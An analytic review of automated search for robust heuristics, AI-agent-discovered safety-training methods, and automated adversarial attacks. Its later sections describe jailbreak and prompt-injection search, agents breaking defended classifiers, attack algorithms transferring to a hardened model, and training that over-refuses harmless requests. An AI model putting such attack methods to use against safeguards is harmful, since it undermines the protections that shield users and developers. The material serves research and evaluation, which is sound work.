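Instead of collecting varied problems in advance, a search can look for the problems on which its current best heuristic fails. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, state the goal as

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon} \; s(h, x'),$$

where $B_\varepsilon$ contains every problem within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some tuning problem. The best heuristic is the one with the highest score on its worst nearby problem. For bin packing, the distance is the average absolute difference between two distributions of item sizes. The limit matters because some heuristic will always look terrible on sufficiently strange items, and those items may never turn up in practice.

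RAISE approximates this goal in a loop:

1. It evolves heuristics in the usual way, starting with five Weibull problems.
2. Every five generations, it takes the best heuristic and searches for a mix of item sizes that hurts it. It builds each mix by adding up to nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate clusters, to the original distribution. If the result is too far from the tuning problems, it pulls the mix back to the distance $\varepsilon$.
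3. It adds the most damaging problem to the tuning set, scores all the heuristics again and continues.

The search for hard problems doesn't use a language model and takes less than 20% of the computing time. The system ranks heuristics by their average performance over the growing set of problems, because ranking by the single worst problem made the search unstable.

Liu, Figalli and colleagues tested the results on 60 datasets. These combined five distributions (uniform, normal, lognormal, exponential and triangular) with three numbers of items and four bin capacities. Averaged over all 60, the waste was:

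| Method | Problems used in the search | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | none | 2.10% |
| EoH | 5 Weibull problems | 5.45% |
| EoH-S, best single heuristic | 128 Weibull problems of many sizes | 2.13% |
| RAISE without hard problems | 5 Weibull problems | 3.60% |
| RAISE | 5 Weibull problems plus hard ones | 1.95% |

Hard problems clearly helped, but mostly by repairing damage that the search had done. The final advantage over Best Fit, which needs no search, was 0.15 percentage points. With 1,000 items, RAISE was slightly worse than Best Fit. With 5,000 items and bins of 200, it beat Best Fit on the lognormal and triangular mixes and lost on the other three. The paper's headline figure, that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times, compares EoH's waste of 5.30% on one exponential dataset with RAISE's 0.27%, not with EoH's own results on the tuning problems.

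The code of RAISE's packing rule helps to explain both the robustness and the small margin. FS1 relied on fixed gaps such as 21 units, whereas RAISE's rule estimates how many future items would fit in the remaining gap, assuming each is about 60% as large as the current one. This estimate adjusts when items and bins grow. The rule also favors the fullest bins, as Best Fit does, so a large difference in performance between the two would be surprising.

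RAISE's waste depended heavily on $\varepsilon$. On the datasets with 5,000 items and bins of 200, it averaged 2.86% with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, 1.67% with 0.002, 2.02% with 0.005 and 1.93% with 0.010, compared with 1.95% for Best Fit. The main results use 0.002, the best of the four on these test problems, but someone without a sample of the later problems couldn't make that choice.

It is also unclear how new the five test distributions were to RAISE. Three of them closely match shapes that the search for hard problems could add:

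| Test distribution | Among the nine shapes? | Waste without hard problems | Waste with hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | yes | 4.94% | 2.54% |
| Normal | yes | 5.32% | 2.85% |
| Triangular | yes | 5.11% | 2.43% |
| Exponential | similar to one that favors small items | 1.21% | 0.48% |
| Lognormal | no | 1.40% | 1.45% |

The hard problems cut waste by about half or more on the four test distributions that resembled one of the nine shapes, but didn't reduce it on lognormal items, which resembled none of them. With only five distributions, this could be a coincidence, especially as the heuristics already did fairly well on lognormal items. But the results don't rule out that RAISE mainly prepares heuristics for shapes its designers thought of.

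The bin-packing comparisons cover only shifted mixes, so they can't show whether robustness worsens results on the original Weibull problems. The tests for the paper's other two tasks can show this, because they include the distribution and size used in the search. In job scheduling, scored as total time relative to a lower bound, RAISE reached 1.238 on the original kind of problem and EoH reached 1.246. In vehicle routing, RAISE scored 0.935 and EoH 0.930. Lower scores are better in both tasks. Each figure is based on five problems, and the differences are under 1% and point in opposite directions, so any loss from robustness was too small to detect.

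The scheduling results suggest that rules found for bin packing carry over unusually poorly. On the original scheduling problems, EoH's rule beat the best simple rule by 0.152. Averaged over all five distributions, it kept 84% of that gain with 10 machines and 93% with 20 machines, even though EoH's search used no hard problems. This left RAISE little room for improvement in scheduling.

### Explaining failures, or avoiding hard problems

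RAISE changes only the scores and gives the language model no information about why a heuristic failed. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi Babaahmadi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that gives the model problems on which a heuristic underperforms and an explanation of the cause, and designs specialized code for different regions of the input space. The resulting heuristics performed about 28 times better than FunSearch's in the worst case and better on average, with a similar running time.

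The worst case and the average both improved here, so greater robustness didn't reduce overall performance. The specialized code may explain this, because a program that treats different inputs differently doesn't have to compromise between them. If the program detects the region by itself, it also doesn't need hindsight, as EoH-S does.

The factor of 28 is less impressive than it sounds, because FunSearch optimizes average performance and not the worst case. One extra rule for identical items would stop FS1 from wasting half its bins on items of size 70, and would hardly change its results on the original mix. A measured worst case is also only the worst problem found so far, whereas the 1.7 guarantee for Best Fit covers every problem.

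Liu, Figalli and colleagues criticize the Microsoft system for setting no limit on how unusual its hard problems may be, but their own evidence on this point is mixed. One version of RAISE without the limit wasted 2.01%, almost the same as the full system's 1.95%, while another wasted 5.96%. They describe the missing part in nearly the same way for both versions, so the difference is hard to interpret.

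Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DHEvo*, take the opposite approach and keep the problems on which heuristics do best. They work on mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some quantities must be whole numbers. A diving heuristic looks for a quick solution by rounding one quantity at a time and solving the remaining linear program after each step. DHEvo evolves such heuristics together with the problems used to score them:

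1. It draws a sample of problems from one class, such as auctions in which buyers bid on bundles of goods.
2. For each problem, a group of language-model agents writes, reviews and improves several heuristics, and DHEvo keeps the best one.
3. It ranks the pairs of problem and heuristic by how close the heuristic came to the optimal solution, and keeps the top pairs.
4. It uses those heuristics as the starting point for another round on those problems, and at the end it chooses the heuristics with the best average over the surviving problems.

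The reasoning is that a high score marks a problem as representative of its class, while unusual problems would pull the search toward special cases. For each of four classes, Zhang, Li and colleagues searched with 25 or 50 problems and tested on 100 others from the same class. They report that DHEvo outperformed both human-designed heuristics and those from earlier language-model systems. These results concern variation within a class and provide little evidence about other kinds of problem.

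A high score may also mean that a problem is easy. Zhang, Li and colleagues link high scores to problems where the linear program without the whole-number requirement already gives nearly the right answer. If so, DHEvo's heuristics might help only on easy problems, as happened when Lingeling's tuning set left out the hard ones. An average over 100 test problems might hide this if most of them are easy. Ranking the test problems by difficulty and comparing the gains on the easiest and hardest would show whether this is the case.

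## Safety training methods found by AI agents

Researchers can test whether a safety training method for language models transfers by trying it on a new dataset, a new way of provoking bad behavior or a larger model. Both Anthropic studies described earlier for their agents' cheating included such tests. In the April 2026 study, the agents' best method worked almost as well on one new task as on the original and about half as well on another, while a different method did not measurably improve a commercial model. In the August study, the agents' methods improved results on a withheld benchmark for all ten problems, and on larger models too.

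### April: learning from a weaker model's labels

Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, to train a model with 4 billion parameters using labels from a model an eighth of its size. On the main dataset, a label says which of two chat responses is better, and the smaller model often gets this wrong. The measure of success was the **performance gap recovered**:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{trained}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}.$$

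Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weaker model's performance, $P_{\text{trained}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on the weaker model's labels, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the strong model has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker model.

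Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data in effect guided their search. Their 0.97 is therefore closer to a tuning score than to a held-out score.

To test transfer, the researchers applied two of the agents' top methods to two new tasks, judging answers to math problems and judging computer programs. They retuned the hyperparameters but changed nothing else. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on math and lowered performance on code.

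The agents' method scored 0.97 on chat and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double that of the best human-tuned method, which must therefore have scored roughly 0.23. The agents' lead over the human-tuned methods fell from 0.74 on chat to about 0.24 on code, so their method kept about a third of its gain over those methods. It kept about half of its gain over the weak teacher.

The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on predictions the strong model made before any training, which were much less accurate on code than on math.

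A similar dependence seems to have caused the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The method in that trial tries to work out which of the weaker model's labels are wrong:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers one response.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher's label is for each example, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the two models agree.
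3. It combines the two sources with Bayes' rule to get the probability that each response is the better one.
4. It trains the strong model on those probabilities, uses the trained model's predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats this once.

Suppose the teacher prefers response B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. If the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

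$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 61\%,$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the combined probability is 42% and the teacher's choice stands. When the strong model has no clear preferences, the method changes few labels and has little effect.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that Sonnet 4's base model had preferences too weak to correct many labels on the production data. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect the problem was how they measured the preferences. They asked the model for a single-letter answer, A or B, without letting it reason first. They also tried only one method.

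The technical report identifies the method that failed on Sonnet 4 as one that scored 0.78 on chat, not the one that scored 0.97. The failure is therefore not direct evidence about the best method. However, Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' "most effective method", and *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a news report in The Decoder, also describes it as the winning one.

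The researchers worried that the agents would accumulate tricks that suited only one dataset. The length and complexity of the agents' code rose early in the search, then leveled off while the PGR kept improving. But a simple method does not necessarily transfer. The one they tried on Sonnet 4 has only four steps, but it needs a strong model that already has clear preferences about the data.

### August: ten problems with several benchmarks each

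Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommended that future searches use several datasets, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner did so in the August study. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to find a training method for one problem at a time. Each candidate method trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Agents were not allowed to train the model to copy a stronger model's behavior, so most methods trained it partly on its own answers.

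For each problem, three to five benchmarks guided the search. On benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_K)^{1/K}$ for $K$ benchmarks, which counts as zero if any share is zero or negative. With three benchmarks, it compares with an ordinary average as follows:

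| Share of the gap closed on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 90%, 90%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |

The geometric mean favors a method that helps on all three benchmarks, whereas an ordinary average would favor one that does very well on two and nothing on the third. Doubling the share of the gap closed on any one benchmark raises the overall score by the same factor, so going from 1% to 2% on the weakest benchmark helps the score as much as going from 45% to 90% on another. In one restricted search on sycophancy, the best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%.

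Using several benchmarks protects against narrow gains only if the benchmarks differ. For deception, all three benchmarks were parts of a single one, MASK.

After the search, the researchers tested on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also ran the training methods on larger models:

| Problem | Gap closed in the search | What was new in the withheld benchmark | Size of the larger model |
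|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another family of jailbreaks and a new grader | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes and new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from a benchmark used in the search | 3.7× |
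| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark used in the search | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback | 2× |

For all ten problems, the method that ranked first in the search beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. If the methods had no effect, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 1,000. The gains also held on the larger models. For four problems, the larger model came from a different developer, which makes the test harder.

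The researchers deliberately chose withheld benchmarks that test the same underlying cause of the bad behavior as the original ones. A model that lies under pressure has a different fault from one that lies because someone told it to, and a remedy for one fault might not help with the other. The results therefore show transfer to new situations within a problem, but not to related problems.

They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge scores the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every problem, and so did the larger models.

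Some of these tests are more independent than others. The first-ranked method's result on the withheld benchmark is free of selection bias. But for the audits and the larger models, the researchers chose among the top three methods by their scores on the withheld benchmark, then used that same benchmark to test the larger models. The resulting bias should be modest, because the luckiest of three equally good methods scores on average only 0.85 standard deviations above its true score. The audits are better evidence for the chosen methods, because nobody used them to select a method in the main experiments.

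### How much the last part of the search added

A higher search score didn't always mean a safer model. For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking. The table shows the audit scores, where lower is safer:

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
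| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked method achieved most of the improvement that the top-ranked method did. On deception, the top-ranked method was no better than the middle one, and the method near the bottom was worse than no training, even though it had slightly improved every search benchmark.

One possible reason is that the best methods differed mainly in how well they suited the particular benchmarks, much as the ranking of Clasp's best settings on LABS changed with new problems. Another is that small models can't become much safer in 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two problems are too few to tell.

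Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the problems. The method for reward hacking also lowered math scores by 10 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but scores for following instructions are unlikely to have fallen in all ten cases by chance. The study rejected methods that clearly reduced performance on tests of general knowledge, math or following instructions, but this check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability, a qualification missing from the original abstract.

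### Searching on a single benchmark

To find out whether the use of several benchmarks explained the transfer, Chen and colleagues repeated two of the searches with only one.

For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes, a team searched only on a benchmark called Open Prompt Injection. The researchers then tested the winning method on the other benchmarks for that problem:

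| Benchmark | Gap closed | Share of the search gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (used in the search) | 70.9% | |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% | 98% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% | 3% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% | −17% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the method was specific to one benchmark. But it transferred almost perfectly to InjecAgent, the withheld benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. Since a narrow method can pass that test, the main study's success on InjecAgent is weak evidence about whether several benchmarks are necessary. These results also show that a conclusion about transfer can depend heavily on which single benchmark is withheld.

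The jailbreak experiment was larger, with three teams of eight agents and each team searching on a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. Together they proposed 1,188 methods. Of these, 453 went through training and scoring, and 405 passed the checks for general ability and excessive refusal. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

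Almost none of the improvement carried over to scores that the teams had not used. The researchers tested each team's winning method on three such scores. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team on a scale from 0 to 1, with one score rising and two falling.

That average is hard to interpret because one of its three scores, according to the web version of Chen and colleagues' paper, is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. A method that made a model refuse more of everything could raise the two jailbreak scores and lower this one, leaving the average near zero. But this can't explain the whole result if two of the three scores fell, because at least one of those two must be a jailbreak score.

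During the search, scoring on a single benchmark also favored methods that made models refuse too often. On HarmBench, the methods that failed the refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected method produced a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests, well below the 58% minimum.

The researchers advise agents to search on as many benchmarks as possible. Their experiments support using more than one, but they didn't systematically compare different numbers of benchmarks for the same problem, or keep the number fixed and vary how different the benchmarks were. The DiscoBench experiment with 1, 5, 10 and 30 tasks is better evidence that more variety keeps helping, although it was about the instructions given to agents, not safety training.

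### Searching directly on larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran searches on much larger models and scored all candidates with Petri audits. In the most ambitious search, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had some initial training in good behavior but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could only create training data, not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten problems together, and the researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened any of them, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognize a test.

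In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

This result shows that an agent can search successfully on a production-scale model, but it doesn't test whether the method it found works elsewhere. The 65% comes from the same model and the same kind of audit that the agent used in its search, so it is a tuning score. A different audit might show a wider gap to the released model. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a company would normally do before releasing a model.

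Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, measured by the number of training examples. The comparison is uneven because the agent's data had to address only ten problems, while production training has to cover many more, and because the early version had already learned from some alignment data.

Two searches, each a week long, on openly available models with 32 and 72 billion parameters ran into the same problem as the single-benchmark jailbreak searches. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6%, while a rejected method scored 48.0%. The rejected method did better on nine of the ten problems, but the model trained with it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections on the 32-billion-parameter model. Without the check for excessive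 refusal, the search would have returned a less useful model with a much better safety score.

### Why the two studies differ

Searching against several benchmarks probably accounts for some of the difference between April and August. This explanation best fits the researchers' own advice, and the jailbreak experiment supports it. In the main study, a search on HarmBench and two parts of JailbreakBench found a method that also worked on StrongREJECT. Searches on one benchmark at a time, with the same small model, found methods whose gains mostly disappeared elsewhere. This comparison covers only one problem and can't show how much of the difference the number of benchmarks explains, and the prompt-injection result is mixed.

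**An easier baseline** explains at least as much. In August, a method counted as a success if it beat an untrained model, and the researchers had chosen models with plenty of room to improve. By a similar standard, April's best method also succeeded on both new tasks, math and code, because it beat the weak teacher on each. Its code result looks less impressive only because it scored half as high there as on chat. Ten successes out of ten show that the August methods helped, but not how much, because small and large gains counted equally.

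The August study also had a harder baseline, 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on the search benchmarks for all seven problems the researchers worked on. The study didn't run the human ideas on the withheld benchmarks, so it's unclear whether the agents' methods would have kept that lead there.

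**The tasks differ** in what a method needs from the model. Many of the April methods had to extract information from the strong model that the weak labels lacked, and this failed when the strong model had little of that information. The August methods mostly had to change how a model uses abilities it already has, for example by getting it to keep giving a correct answer when a user presses it to say something false.

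The August agents also relied mainly on published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one kind of answer over another. Other researchers had already used such techniques on other models, which may be why the agents' methods carried over so reliably.

Another experiment only partly supports this idea. Chen and colleagues ran two searches that accepted only methods an AI judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, the search score rose from 23% to 34%, but the resulting model did worse in the audit and was barely better than the untrained one. On power seeking, the search score stayed at 41%, yet the model did much better in the audit. Because there was only one search for each problem, these results could be due to chance.

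The test conditions also differed much more from the search conditions in April's production trial. That trial changed the model, the data and the training software at once, and Sonnet 4 is almost certainly far larger than a model with 4 billion parameters. In August, no method was transferred to a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The Opus 4.8 trial avoided the problem because the search ran on the large model from the start.

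So the August results don't contradict the failure on Sonnet 4. Nobody has reported applying a method found in August on a small model to a production model. Such a test is hard to build into a search. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) gives an example of a problem that is hard to turn into a score: whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

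No independent group appears to have replicated either study. The two share authors, come from the same company and use its models as agents, and the August study also used its models as auditor and judge. The code for both is public, so other groups could repeat them. The most informative replication would run the April task with one dataset and then with several, keeping the models and baseline the same, to separate the effect of varied benchmarks from the other differences between the studies.

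## Attacks found by automated search

Attacks on AI systems suit automated search because it is easy to check whether the model failed. How well a discovered attack works on other models depends first on whether the attacker reuses a fixed input or an attack algorithm. A fixed input is a particular image or piece of text that has to work unchanged on the next model. An attack algorithm, like those that agents wrote in *Claudini*, is run again on each model and can produce a different input each time.

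Let $a(f)$ be the input that algorithm $a$ produces against model $f$. This input also fools a second model $g$ only if the two models share a weak spot. If an attacker instead runs the algorithm on $g$ to produce $a(g)$, $g$ only needs to have some weak spot that the algorithm can find. However, running the algorithm on $g$ takes many queries and often a full copy of the model, while anyone can send a fixed input to a model they know nothing about.

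### One search, two kinds of reuse

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which can mislabel a photo after changes too small for a person to notice. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, searched for good combinations of existing attacks. They ran the search on one CIFAR-10 classifier that its developers had hardened by adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Then they ran the resulting algorithm on classifiers with other designs, hardened in the same way. In a separate experiment they searched for attacks whose fixed inputs would carry over, by making the inputs on one classifier and scoring them on another. The table shows robust accuracy for the two designs that appear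 in both experiments:

| Classifier under attack | Fixed inputs made on another classifier | Algorithm found on another classifier | Algorithm found on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 58.3% or 63.9% | 42.2% | 42.1% |
| Inception | 60.8% or 66.2% | 47.7% | 47.6% |

The two figures for fixed inputs come from inputs made on two different classifiers. Moving the algorithm to a new classifier made it about a tenth of a point less effective than searching there directly. Fixed inputs left at least 13 points more of the images correctly labeled, even though this search had rewarded inputs that carried over to other classifiers. The two experiments may have used separately trained copies of the classifiers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

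The search for fixed inputs also tended to select attacks that were not the strongest on the original classifier. An input that fits one classifier very closely apparently works less well on others, which resembles overtuning of a single input.

### Attack algorithms on unfamiliar classifiers

That an attack still works on a new classifier doesn't show that the search helped there, because existing attacks work on these classifiers too. Mao and colleagues' baseline was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Measured against it, the gains from the search were small everywhere:

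| New target | Gain of the transferred algorithm | Gain of a new search on the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.19 points | 0.28 points | 68% |
| DenseNet | 0.37 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Inception | 0.45 | 0.51 | 88% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.45 | 0.62 | 73% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The last column compares the transferred algorithm with a new search instead of showing the retained gain. That figure would be meaningless here because the algorithm beat AutoAttack by only 0.07 points on what appears to be the original classifier.

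The results on ImageNet are more informative because the gains were larger. On two hardened ImageNet classifiers, the algorithm found on CIFAR-10 beat AutoAttack by 1.7 and 2.1 points, about 95% of the gain from a new search. Changing the defense mattered more than changing the design or the images. On six other defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the algorithm achieved 43% to 100% of the gain from a new search, and on three of them it achieved close to half. Mao and colleagues warn that transfer across defenses is not guaranteed.

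Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, used a different kind of search and had more to gain. They started from an attack that needs only the probabilities a classifier outputs. Its designers had set its schedule by hand, and Yatsura and colleagues trained small neural networks to replace the hand-made choices. The training used a single CIFAR-10 classifier, 1,000 images and a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The next table shows how many points lower robust accuracy was than with the better of two hand-designed versions, on classifiers that the training had not used:

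| Queries per image | 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers | 2 CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2 ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 2,500 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

At 500 and 1,000 queries, the learned attack beat both hand-designed versions on all 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers by at least 2.7 points. This is good evidence that an attack found by searching on one classifier can transfer to others. Yatsura and colleagues point out that the learned part receives no dataset-specific information, which probably helps for the same reason that Celo2 benefited from learning less than VeLO did.

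The gain on CIFAR-10 almost disappears at 5,000 queries, five times the limit used in training. This could happen even if the learned version transfers, because with enough queries the hand-designed versions find nearly all the images that it does, which leaves less to gain. The ImageNet column fits this explanation. On one of those classifiers, robust accuracy was still about 38% after 5,000 queries, well above the 25% listed under stronger attacks, so the attacks could still improve. The ImageNet figures are rough, though, because each accuracy used to calculate them has a standard error of about one percentage point.

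The learned attack made its largest gains on undefended ImageNet classifiers when it had to produce one particular wrong label, lowering accuracy by up to 35 points more than the baseline. But this comparison used only one hand-designed version, so it may overstate the learned attack's advantage. In the easier test, where any wrong label counted, the learned attack was 0.3 points worse than the baseline on one of the three classifiers at 2,500 and 5,000 queries.

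### A new search for every defense

When a defense is unusual, an attacker may do better to run the search again on that defense than to reuse the algorithm it found earlier. In 2020 many researchers doubted that a search could tailor attacks to individual defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around 13 published defenses by hand. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to each defense, "cannot be automated".

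A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They broke existing adaptive attacks into reusable components and had a program search for the best combination, running a new search for each of 24 defended classifiers. Their results therefore show whether one search method works on many defenses, but not whether an attack found on one classifier works on another.

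On ten of the 24 defenses, the attacks found by search lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack did. On one of the ten, the gain reached that range only with a much longer time limit. It was 1.4 points at the usual limit and 47 points at the longer one, where the attack took 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack.

On five top-ranked classifiers hardened by adversarial training, the search results differed from AutoAttack's by less than 0.1 points. All the attacks found were variations of a single attack that AutoAttack already contains. AutoAttack already suited these classifiers, as Lingeling suited the IBM problems, so search improved little on it. Search helped most on defenses that worked in unfamiliar ways.

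Yao and colleagues also tested the search on three defenses that experts had already broken, using attacks that the program could not simply look up. For one of the three, they removed the component known to work. Robust accuracy was:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Expert's attack | Search without the expert's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 77.6% | 31.6% | 39.5%, or 26.9% with a longer sequence of attacks |
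| Xiao and colleagues | 5.4% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | 6.3% | 0% | 3.1% |

In the first case the program beat the experts, but only when it could combine eight attacks instead of three. It came close in the other two. These three cases are the closest the study comes to a test on held-out problems. However, Yao and colleagues built their set of components from earlier adaptive attacks, so the program started with a lot of human knowledge. They thought automation could not yet invent truly new attacks.

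AI agents can write the attack code themselves, which removes the need for a fixed set of components. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the code of 75 defended image classifiers. Of these, 51 were real research implementations. The other 24 came from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten published defenses to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. An agent broke a defense if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The first results appeared in March 2025, and in the later conference version Carlini and colleagues added stronger agents:

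| Agent | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 75% and the 21% from the first version belong to different models, though people often quote them together. Of those two models, the one that scored higher on the exercises broke fewer real defenses, so someone who chose an agent by its exercise score would have picked the worse one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were almost level on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

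Much of the drop seems to come from software problems rather than stronger defenses. In 20 of the 51 real cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at the first step, getting the defended classifier to run in a usable form. In the first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Such failures are weak evidence about whether the defenses are sound, and better programming ability alone would remove many of them. The agents in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better on both sets.

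Some of the 75 defenses already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the scores much, because giving an agent the paper describing an attack did not significantly raise the agent's success rate.

### Language models

*Claudini* reports the clearest transfer of an attack algorithm between language models. An agent searched on three models of about 7 billion parameters each, using the same random-text task on which another agent found its shortcut. Its best algorithm then succeeded in all 50 test cases on a 70-billion-parameter model hardened against prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best existing method after conventional tuning. That tuning had kept improving scores on the tuning problems after scores on held-out problems stopped improving. All these algorithms need full access to the model under attack,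 so an outsider can't run them directly on a commercial model whose parameters are private.

Fixed inputs don't need that access, but they have carried over much less reliably. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested inputs made on one language model against others, using 13 openly available models, and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. The inputs often kept working on the same model when the harmful request changed, so transfer to a new model seems to have been harder than transfer to a new request.

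Part of the contrast with *Claudini* may come from the choice of targets. Some of the 13 models had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and these were very hard to attack even with inputs made specifically for them. An input from elsewhere could therefore fail on such a model because the model resists attacks in general. A fair test would first run a strong algorithm on every model, then count how many of the successful inputs also work on the others. Mao and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers come closer to this, because the same designs appear in both.

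### Weaknesses in shared mathematics

Separately trained models have different parameters, so an attacker usually has to compute a new input for each. Systems that use the same encryption method have different secret keys, but they all depend on the same mathematical problem being hard to solve. A faster way of solving it helps an attacker against all of them, just as the three-multiplication trick works for all complex numbers.

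AI has now found weaknesses of this kind. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the methods have, and switching to another company's software would not remove them.

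Such an attack works only against systems that rely on the same mathematics. According to the statement, the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematical principles. The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

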